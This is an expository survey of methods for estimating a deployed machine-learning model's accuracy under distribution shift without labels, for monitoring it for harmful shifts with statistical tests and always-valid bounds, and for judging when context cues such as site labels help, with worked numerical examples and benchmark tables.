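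| Validation | 740 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 80% | 80% |
| New, shares balance | 600 | 50 | 50 | 300 | 65% | 65% |
| New, many confident errors | 450 | 200 | 50 | 300 | 65% | 50% |

A model can make confident errors like those in the last row when it relies on a misleading pattern. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Most of the blond people in its training data are women, and models trained on it tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond.

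### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train a second network on the same data from a different random starting point, and estimate accuracy as the share of new inputs on which the two networks agree. This estimate can be too high because the networks may make the same mistakes. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, both networks are right on 65, each is right alone on another 5, and both give the same wrong answer on 20. They agree on 85 inputs, but each is right on only 70. Zang and colleagues point out that such shared errors are likely under shift, since the networks have the same training data and design. The 2026 paper *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* adds guidance from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that copes well with many kinds of data.

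Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a less direct way, with a whole collection of networks. Earlier research had found that, under many shifts, networks' accuracies on familiar and new data lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of networks then also lies on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An operator can find the agreement line without labels and use it in place of the accuracy line:

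1. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the validation set and on the new inputs.
2. Convert these shares with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes the relationship closer to a straight line. Then fit Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + b.
3. Apply the same a and b to the validation accuracy of each network.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 90% accuracy on familiar images, Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.282. The line gives 0.870 × 1.282 − 0.239 = 0.876, and Φ(0.876) is 0.81, so the estimated accuracy in fog is 81%. The true accuracy line gives 80%.

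A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new inputs. If the two lines coincide, then for any pair of networks

average Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(new agreement) + a × [average Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement)]

Each pair gives one equation with two unknown accuracies. Three networks give three equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies.

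The table shows the average error of each method in percentage points, for some of the shifts that Baek and colleagues tested.

| New inputs | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Average confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
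| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 0.27 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 2.46 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

On the last two collections, neither accuracy nor agreement lies close to a line. The agreement line explains 23% of the variation on Camelyon17 and 42% on iWildCam, compared with over 97% on the shifts where the method works well. An operator can see this poor fit without labels and treat the estimate with caution, which is the method's main advantage over ATC. ALine-D was still more accurate than ATC on both collections, though average confidence was slightly more accurate on iWildCam.

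This warning depends on a pattern that researchers have observed but not proved. Baek and colleagues had no explanation for the pattern, and it seems specific to neural networks. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the agreement line had a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line.

The method also worked with copies saved during the training of a single network, instead of many networks. The average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

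### Using the expected mix of classes

A model may be confident about every input yet predict only a few of its classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines confidence with dispersity, which is how widely the predictions spread over the classes. One such score is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a matrix in which each row holds the model's class probabilities for one input. It is high when individual predictions are confident and together cover many classes. It indicates which batches are harder, but its value is not an accuracy.

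Confidence optimal transport (COT) and a method that Zang and colleagues developed for radar both use optimal transport to estimate a model's error rate. They pair the model's outputs with a set of labels that has the same class proportions as the training data, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. The average mismatch is the estimate.

Suppose 30% of the training echoes contained a target, but the detector reports a target in only 100 of 1,000 new echoes, with 95% confidence in every answer. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 5%. But if 30% of the new echoes also contain targets, the detector must have missed at least 200 of those 300. Optimal transport pairs 200 "no target" outputs with "target" labels, at a mismatch of 0.95 each, and the other 800 outputs with matching labels, at 0.05 each. The estimated error rate is then (200 × 0.95 + 800 × 0.05) /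 1,000 = 23%.

Average confidence misses this problem because it effectively compares the outputs with the detector's own predictions. Zang and colleagues prove that no other set of labels gives a smaller mismatch with the outputs, so their estimated error rate is never lower than the one from average confidence. But their method assumes that targets are as common as before. If only 10% of the new echoes contain targets, the detector may be right 95% of the time, and the 23% estimate is much too high.

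### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues show that this dependence on assumptions is unavoidable. Two situations can have the same unlabelled inputs and model outputs but different true labels, and therefore different accuracies. An estimator receives the same data in both, so it must return the same number even though the accuracies differ.

Consider a model that predicts illness whenever a patient has a certain warning sign. In the familiar data, 180 of 1,000 patients have the sign, and half of those are ill. In a new batch, 500 of 1,000 have it. There are at least two possible reasons:

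- The hospital now admits more patients with the sign, but the sign means the same as before, so half of those who have it are ill. This is covariate shift.
- An outbreak has made more patients ill, and the sign is as common among the ill, and among the healthy, as it was before. Researchers call this label shift.

| Patients | Sign, ill | Sign, healthy | No sign, ill | No sign, healthy | Accuracy |
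|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 90% |
| New, covariate shift | 250 | 250 | 6 | 494 | 74% |
| New, label shift | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |

The model flags the same 500 patients in both cases. The sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan were ambiguous in a similar way.

If the model is calibrated on familiar data, its confidence is 50% for patients with the sign and 98.8% for the others. Average confidence, DoC and importance weighting all estimate accuracy at 74%, which is correct under covariate shift and 16 points too low under label shift. Importance weighting reweights the labelled familiar data to match the new inputs, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. Here each familiar patient with the sign gets a weight of 500/180, and each of the others 500/820.

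Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the model, the labelled familiar data and the unlabelled new inputs determine its accuracy on the new inputs only if they also determine p(y | x), the correct rule for labelling those inputs. If two different rules fit the data, a model could follow one of them where they disagree, and its predictions there would be right if that rule is correct but wrong if the other is. A larger unlabelled batch doesn't help, because it improves the estimate of p(x) but adds no information about p(y | x).

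The covariate shift assumption solves the problem only where new inputs resemble familiar ones. In the example, the familiar data include many patients with the sign, so we know how often such patients are ill. If a kind of patient never appeared in the familiar data, knowing that the rule is unchanged doesn't help, because we have no labels for such patients. The operator then needs a further assumption about how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, such as the one behind ATC.

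The same limit applies to related tasks, such as building prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that two new distributions can produce identical unlabelled data but require different thresholds for these sets. Without new labels, a method that is reliable for both distributions must make its sets larger than necessary for one of them. Information about the environment or a few new labels can rule out some of the possibilities.

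### How the estimators rank models in practice

Yu and colleagues tested ten estimators on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, they measured Spearman's rank correlation between each estimator's scores and the true accuracies of 30 to 120 models. A correlation of 1 means the estimator puts the models in the right order, and −1 means it reverses the order.

The next table averages these correlations over the four datasets with artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, and over the other 25, whose shifts come from changes like new cameras, regions or artistic styles. "Effective" is the number of datasets on which the correlation exceeds 0.7, Yu and colleagues' standard. COTT is a version of COT that uses a threshold as ATC does. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly.

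| Estimator | Artificial corruptions | Natural shifts | Camelyon17 | CelebA | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.862 | 0.649 | 0.296 | 0.392 | 19 of 29 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.909 | 0.626 | −0.637 | 0.162 | 20 of 29 |
| COTT | 0.913 | 0.542 | 0.668 | −0.825 | 18 of 29 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.752 | 0.472 | −0.513 | 0.027 | 15 of 27 |
| DoC | 0.692 | 0.187 | −0.506 | 0.369 | 5 of 29 |

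Every method did worse on natural shifts. Yu and colleagues conclude that researchers have relied too much on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers used most often. Some earlier papers also compared only models with the same architecture, and most of the correlations they reported were above 0.95.

However, estimators sometimes do better on natural shifts than on artificial ones. Only two of the ten estimators were effective on TinyImageNet-C, a set of small corrupted images, but nine were effective on NICO++, which shows familiar objects against new backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easier because its shift is mostly covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input stays the same. This fits the theory, since ATC and DoC work best under that kind of shift.

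The hardest datasets were CelebA, Waterbirds and CheXpert, where the test set contains only the group on which models usually do worst, such as blond men in CelebA. Averaged over all ten estimators, the correlations were 0.042, 0.059 and −0.248. To check whether testing on any narrow group would lower the correlations this much, the researchers tested five estimators on one class at a time from the image collection PACS. The average correlations were between 0.637 and 0.786, so a more likely cause is the misleading patterns that models learn, such as the link between blond hair and women.

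COTT's strongly negative result on CelebA probably has another cause. Blond people are a minority in the training data, but nearly everyone in the test set is blond. The more blond people a model classifies correctly, the further its predictions are from the training proportions, and the lower COTT's estimate of its accuracy.

Rank correlation is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show how close an estimate is to the true accuracy, which someone running a single model needs to know. An estimator that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a rank correlation of 1.

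### Treating each class separately

The estimators above use the same correction or threshold for every class, but a model's reliability can depend on which class it predicts. Suppose a skin classifier labels 900 of 1,000 validation images benign, with 97% confidence and 95% accuracy. It labels the other 100 malignant, with 80% confidence and 50% accuracy. Its overall confidence is 95.3% and its overall accuracy is 90.5%, so DoC subtracts 4.8 points.

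In a new batch, the classifier labels half of the images malignant, while its confidence and accuracy for each predicted class stay the same. Average confidence is now 88.5%, and DoC estimates an accuracy of 83.7%, but the true accuracy is 72.5%. A class-specific version would estimate accuracy correctly by subtracting 2 percentage points from the confidence of benign predictions and 30 from that of malignant ones.

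*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) learns these differences from the logits. It places points, called anchors, among the logits of validation images. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated probability that a nearby prediction is right, and training adjusts the anchors until these probabilities fit the known right and wrong answers. If an input is too far from all the anchors, the method treats the prediction as a random guess and assigns it a probability of one divided by the number of classes. The estimated accuracy is the average probability over the new batch.

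Unlike a method based on softmax probabilities, ALSA can tell apart the earlier example's logit vectors, (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6), because they point in different directions. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| New inputs | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 (office objects from another source) | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
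| Amazon reviews, first subgroup | 5.90 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| Waterbirds | 1.55 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |

ALSA was much better than ATC when the source or the mix of groups changed, but worse on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2. An operator who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect might still prefer ALSA, because its largest error in the table is 7.77 points, compared with 41.55 for ATC.

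In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fit existing estimators separately for each predicted class. For example, if 90% of the validation images that the model classifies as benign are benign, they set ATC's threshold for that class so that the model's confidence exceeds it on 90% of the images classified as benign. They tested this on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with classifiers trained on few examples of some classes, and on skin images from seven other collections. Temperature scaling, in the table below, divides the logits by a constant so that average confidence matches accuracy on the validation set.

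| Estimator | Error, same settings for all classes | Error, separate settings |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The gains were larger for segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels of, say, a brain lesion. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most pixels are background, so Li and colleagues estimated the F1 score, a measure of overlap between the marked area and the true one. Separate settings reduced the average error from 12.88 to 4.73 points on two-dimensional heart scans, and from 15.41 to 4.69 on three-dimensional scans of the brain and prostate.

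Combining several estimators also helped. For classification accuracy, the combination had an error of 3.09 points, 36% lower than the best existing method's 4.86.

Separate settings don't protect against every change in the mix of classes. When a CIFAR-10 test set contained only the two rarest classes, separate settings reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most purposes. Li and colleagues intend their method mainly for changes in how a scanner or clinic produces images. They advise users to check that the patients are similar, that the labels mean the same thing and, ideally, that each class is about as common as before.

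For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample of the new inputs. If the model's accuracy is 65%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen inputs has a standard error of 4.8 points, whatever the kind of shift. This is about as precise as ALine-D was on Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

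## Monitoring a deployed model for harmful shift

As inputs arrive, the operator of a deployed model has to decide repeatedly whether to intervene. A monitor automates this decision. It should raise an alarm soon after the model gets worse, and rarely otherwise.

### Tests that react to any change

A traditional monitor runs a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data differ too much to have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of applying such tests to images. The best method overall ran old and new images through the classifier and compared the softmax probabilities for each class. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000.

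Some of the detected changes were harmless. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the test images differ detectably from the training images, partly because the sixes are more open and less tilted. A difference that large between the sixes would arise by chance less than once in a billion times, but it did not hurt the classifier. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise objects photographed from one range of angles and was then given photographs taken from the opposite side. The test detected the change, but accuracy did not fall.

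Rabanser and colleagues proposed an early heuristic for judging whether a shift is harmful. A second classifier learns to distinguish new images from old ones, and a person labels the images that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole batch, but it can overstate the harm because it selects the most unusual images. If 1% of the new images are badly blurred and the model misreads all of them, its accuracy on the selected images could be zero, even though the blur lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

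### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose a hospital runs a two-sample test on each day's scans, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Pooling all the scans collected so far doesn't solve the problem, because random variation could still push the result of each new test past the threshold.

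Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ran simulations with a bound that should have had a 10% chance of being wrong. It was wrong 10% of the time when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point quickly exceeded 10%.

One correction divides the 10% among the tests, allowing 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and so on. By the tenth test, the allowance is only 0.01%, so the monitor needs much stronger evidence to raise an alarm. Shrinking the allowance more slowly helps, but the monitor still needs more evidence than necessary because the correction ignores how much successive tests have in common.

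Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by accumulating evidence in a way that remains valid however often the operator checks. But they test for any change, harmful or not. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the martingales behaved similarly during a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first deployed input, because the deployed inputs were consistent with one another.

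### An alarm for harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test directly whether the model has become worse. Its risk is its average loss, which equals its error rate if each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. A shift is harmful if

current risk > original risk + tolerance

Any other shift is benign, however easy it is to detect. Because inputs may drift, current risk means the running risk, which is the average since monitoring began. The method has three steps:

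1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the original risk from labelled validation inputs.
2. As labels for deployed inputs arrive, update a lower confidence bound on the current risk. This bound must be valid at all times, meaning that the chance of its ever being too high is limited.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose a model misclassifies 45 of 1,000 validation inputs. Its observed risk is 4.5%, and an upper bound with a 2.5% chance of being too low is about 6%. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on current risk passes 9%. If that lower bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

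We can understand the always-valid bound by imagining a gambler who bets that the model's risk is above 9%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total each time. Each error multiplies the money by 1.546, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.946. If the risk is exactly 9%, the bet is fair, because 0.09 × 1.546 + 0.91 × 0.946 = 1. If the risk is lower, the bet is unfavourable. In either case, the gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 40. If the money reaches 40, the monitor can reject a risk of 9% or less, and the chance of it ever doing so wrongly is at most 2.5%. The lower bound is the smallest risk that the same kind of bet has not yet ruled out.

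The table shows what happens if the model now gets 14% of its answers wrong.

| Labelled inputs so far | Errors | Money from betting against 9% | Lower bound on risk | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 3.8 | 5.0% | No |
| 200 | 28 | 14.2 | 8.1% | No |
| 300 | 42 | 53.3 | 9.2% | Yes |

After 100 inputs, the observed error rate is well above 9%, but the evidence is too weak to raise an alarm. If the risk had risen to only 7%, the shift would be benign and the gambler would tend to lose money.

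If the original risk really was 4.5%, then a risk of 8% is harmful, because it exceeds 7.5%. But the monitor will probably never raise an alarm, because its threshold is 9%. A larger validation set would narrow this gap by bringing the upper bound closer to the true original risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that ignores how little the losses vary, would widen the gap by giving an upper bound of 8.8% and an alarm threshold of 11.8%.

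Running risk also responds slowly when errors increase after a long period of good performance. If the model had a 4.5% error rate on its first 1,000 deployed inputs and 14% afterwards, the running risk would not pass 9% until another 900 inputs had arrived. An operator can instead start a new test at every time step and respond to the first alarm from any of them, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, so a 5% limit guarantees an average of only 20 steps or more.

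The method works for any model and any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the loss has a known maximum and the labelled inputs are independent and representative. Simple betting bounds also require the risk to stay constant during deployment, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different always-valid bound when it may drift.

One test of the monitor used handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the corruptions tested, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In another test, the model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor tracked how often the set omitted the correct label. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

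The main obstacle is the need for labels. Labels for missed breast cancers, for example, can arrive three years late, which delays the alarm by the same amount.

### Predicting the model's errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. These predictions can be crude. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle hire, they explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. The monitor therefore uses them only to flag inputs that are likely to have large errors.

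The developer uses labelled data to decide what counts as a large error and how high a predicted error must be to trigger a flag. The aim is to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of false flags below a limit, such as 20%.

Suppose the monitor flags 10% of the calibration inputs, made up of 8% with large errors and 2% that are false flags. In deployment it flags 18%. If false flags still make up at most 2% of inputs, at least 16% must have large errors. The monitor raises an alarm if this figure exceeds the original 8% by more than the tolerance, after allowing for sampling error with an always-valid bound.

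The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags do not become more common. If they rose to 10% of inputs in the example, the share of correctly flagged errors would still be 8%, and an alarm would be false. Unlabelled data cannot verify this assumption, for the same reason they cannot determine a batch's accuracy. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests.

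The monitor was also tested on US census data, with models trained to predict whether a person in one state earned more than $50,000. Each model was then applied to other states and later years, and any increase in error was counted as harmful. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, on average 427 inputs after they began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that tracked the average predicted error caught 1% of the harmful shifts, and 19% of its alarms were false.

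On artificial shifts in four other datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. These percentages depend on how many of the tested shifts were harmful, so they are not the probability of an alarm when a shift is benign.

### Disagreement among plausible models

D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, is based on the idea that models with similar accuracy on familiar data may disagree on inputs where the deployed model is unreliable. It has three stages:

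1. **Train.** The developer trains a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the logits. Sampling from it gives alternative predictions without training more networks.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer draws many batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, D3M samples several sets of predictions, measures how often each set disagrees with the deployed model, and records the highest rate.
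3. **Deploy.** D3M calculates the same maximum for a batch of new inputs, and raises an alarm if it is unusually high compared with the familiar batches.

Suppose the highest disagreement is below 24% on 90% of familiar batches. If one set of predictions then disagrees with the deployed model on 15 of 50 new inputs, or 30%, D3M raises an alarm. The calibration and deployment stages need no labels, and the operator doesn't have to keep the training data, which may contain private medical records.

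The next table shows the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected from batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, with false alarms on familiar batches limited to 10%. Detectron is an earlier method that needs the training data and, during deployment, trains models to disagree.

| New inputs | D3M: 10 | 20 | 50 | Detectron: 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
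| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M's detection rate on the heart disease data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. The operator must wait to collect at least one batch before detecting a shift, and at these detection rates may need several.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on pre-2018 data lost little accuracy in later half-year periods, and D3M raised few alarms at a 5% limit. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures of age groups, its performance fell as the share of unfamiliar patients grew, and D3M detected the shift.

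The theoretical guarantee applies only to an idealised version of D3M that can search every plausible model, whereas D3M itself samples some of them. It also assumes that there are two classes and no concept shift. Under these conditions, and with enough training data, the false-alarm rate for a benign shift is close to the chosen limit. A shift counts as benign here if no plausible model disagrees with the deployed one more than before. If the deployed model reads images from a new scanner correctly but other plausible models would not, the guarantee does not cover the shift, even though it is harmless to the hospital.

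Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which greater disagreement would imply lower accuracy, but no real shift can meet it. The condition requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. The disagreement rate cannot change by more than that distance.

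D3M can also miss harmful shifts. If plausible models disagree as much on familiar inputs as on new ones, the proven detection rate is only about as high as the false-alarm limit. A more accurate deployed model reduces this risk, because fewer alternatives count as plausible.

The false-alarm limit also applies to each batch separately. With a 5% limit and one batch a day, an operator should expect a false alarm about every 20 days even if nothing changes.

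### A few labels and many predictions

Prediction-powered risk monitoring keeps the always-valid alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas but needs fewer true labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to supply synthetic labels for the remaining inputs, then use the true labels to correct its mistakes:

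estimated risk = η × synthetic risk on unlabelled inputs + (true risk − η × synthetic risk) on labelled inputs

The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. Suppose η is 1 and the synthetic labels give an error rate of 8% on 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On another 100 inputs with true labels, the synthetic labels give an error rate of 9%, but the true labels give 12%. The synthetic labels understate the error rate on these 100 inputs by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%.

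Poor synthetic labels make the estimate vary more, but it is still right on average, so the false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about their quality. The labelled inputs must still be a random sample of those the model receives, so labels only from patients whom the model recalled would not be enough. The method can adjust η as it runs, provided it uses only earlier data.

In a test with increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true running risk became harmful at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images, so synthetic labels shortened the delay by about a fifth. A third monitor, which used no labels, raised no alarm during the test.

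Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and other questions. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the running risk became harmful at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using labels alone. With an adjustable η, better synthetic labels made the average alarm earlier, from step 509 with labels from a small model to step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1. When they repeated the test without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% limit.

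The saving in labels is modest. By step 760, the monitor had used 760 true labels. Most of these experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

### Changed populations and broken pipelines

After an alarm, the operator has to decide what to repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) considers a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A sudden rise in apparently inactive users could mean that people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It could also mean that the software failed to match users with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case their behaviour has not changed.

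An estimator that assumes the wrong cause can be very inaccurate. The next table shows its average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which here combines the share of departing users the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Cause of the change | Assume no loss of performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
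| Listening records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats users who only appear inactive as truly inactive, and therefore likely to leave. Optimal transport errs in the opposite direction when behaviour really changes, because it assumes that users who now listen less are as likely to stay as before.

Counterfactual testing recreates data faults and population changes in older data with known labels. Software records can show, for example, that 60% of users' ages are missing or that listening totals are a week old. The method introduces the same faults into the labelled data. It then reweights the users to match the current population, using only information the faults have not affected. Running the model on the altered data gives an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the test with one fault removed gives an estimate of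 how much repairing that fault would help.

In tests on real subscriber data with simulated faults, the combined method had an average F1 error of 6.8 points when data were missing, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no loss. With outdated data, the errors were 8.5, 17.0 and 11.4 points respectively. These estimates are still too inaccurate to detect small losses, and they lack the false-alarm guarantee of an always-valid test.

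They can still help an operator choose between repairs. In week 6 of one simulated 12-week deployment, many user profiles failed to load. Fixing this would have helped little, while correcting a smaller-looking fault in the payment data would have helped most. In week 12, refreshing outdated listening records would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have found fewer of the users who were leaving.

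The method also missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled. The simulated faults did not cause this deterioration, and the reweighting did not reproduce it. Labels for that week would have revealed it, but they took 37 days to arrive.

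## What explicit context cues add

Operators often know something the input does not show, such as which hospital sent a scan or what task a user has in mind. They can give the model this information separately, as an explicit context cue. Whether the cue improves the model's answers depends on what the input already reveals and whether the correct answer differs between environments (data sources with their own characteristics).

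### Kinds of context

An explicit cue can be a site label, which names the environment and so is useful only for sites the model has learned about. It can also be a set of other inputs from the same site, which can describe an environment that was absent from the training data. A statement in a prompt can describe almost anything, including a task or an audience, but the model has to interpret it correctly.

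A model can also infer context from the input. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that diagnoses diseases from magnetic resonance images. These images are not fully standardised, so the classifier should work slightly differently for each brand of scanner. But if the edge of an image shows which brand produced it, the classifier can learn to recognise the brand, and a separate brand label adds nothing.

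Models use incidental background in much the same way, with worse results. The CelebA classifiers, for example, learned to associate blond hair with women. On familiar data, a misleading pattern like this improves predictions just as useful context does, but unlike useful context, it may not hold on new data. A scanner's brand affects its images in any hospital that uses it, but the proportion of blond people who are women can vary between collections of photographs.

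### One reading at two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each send a model data on 100 patients, all with the same blood test reading. The hospitals use different test kits, and 90 of A's patients are ill but only 10 of B's.

| Rule | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "ill" (best at A) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Always answer "healthy" (best at B) | 10% | 90% | 50% |
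| Use the best rule for each site | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Without the site, the model's only information is that half of these patients are ill, so no rule can be expected to beat 50% accuracy. With the site, accuracy rises to 90%. A model trained only at A would classify only 10% of the patients at B correctly, while assigning 90% confidence to each answer. An unfamiliarity score for the reading would not detect the problem, because the reading is equally common at both hospitals.

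If 90% of the patients were ill at both hospitals, "ill" would be the best answer everywhere and the label would add nothing.

A site label can also help without changing the most likely answer. Suppose there are 100 patients at each of two sites, and 90% are ill at site A and 60% at site B. The best answer is "ill" at both, so accuracy is 75% with or without the label. But if the model should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, the label lets it answer at A and defer at B. Without the label, its confidence is 75% for every patient, so it has to defer on all 200.

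### Conditions for useful context

Müller and colleagues express these conditions using mutual information. The quantity I(Y; E | X) is how much knowing the environment E reduces uncertainty about the correct answer Y for someone who already knows the input X. In the first example, uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit without the site and 0.469 bits with it, so the site provides 0.531 bits of information. If 90% of patients were ill at both hospitals, the uncertainty would be 0.469 bits with or without the site, so the site would provide no information.

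Let S be a set of other inputs from the same environment, without their labels. There are three criteria:

- The other inputs help to predict the answer: I(S; Y | X) > 0.
- The other inputs help to identify the environment: I(E; S | X) > 0. This fails if the input alone already reveals where it came from.
- The environment helps to predict the answer: I(Y; E | X) > 0. This fails if the same input has the same meaning everywhere.

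Müller and colleagues prove that other inputs can help to predict the answer only if they help to identify the environment and the environment helps to predict the answer. This is because other patients' readings are related to this patient's diagnosis only through the hospital they share. The readings can't provide more information about the diagnosis than they provide about the hospital, or than the hospital provides about the diagnosis. In the example, even an unlimited number of other readings could provide at most 0.531 bits about the diagnosis.

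Meeting both requirements is not always enough. Suppose clinics differ in which scanner they use and, independently, in which diagnostic guideline they follow. Other scans from a clinic may reveal its scanner, and its guideline may affect the correct label, but the scans carry no information about the guideline. The theorem also covers the case where the other inputs identify the environment with certainty. This problem can't arise there, because the inputs are as good as an environment label and help whenever knowing the environment would help.

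If two environments produce the same mix of inputs, a model cannot tell which one it is in from unlabelled inputs alone, however many it sees. For example, two clinics with similar patients might diagnose hypertension differently, one using the older threshold and the other the newer one. Their blood pressure readings would look the same, so the model would need a site label or a statement of which threshold applies.

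Under pure covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in every environment, so I(Y; E | X) is zero and no context cue can improve on the best model that uses the input alone. Context cues can help under source component shift, where the environment changes both the inputs and their relationship to the answers.

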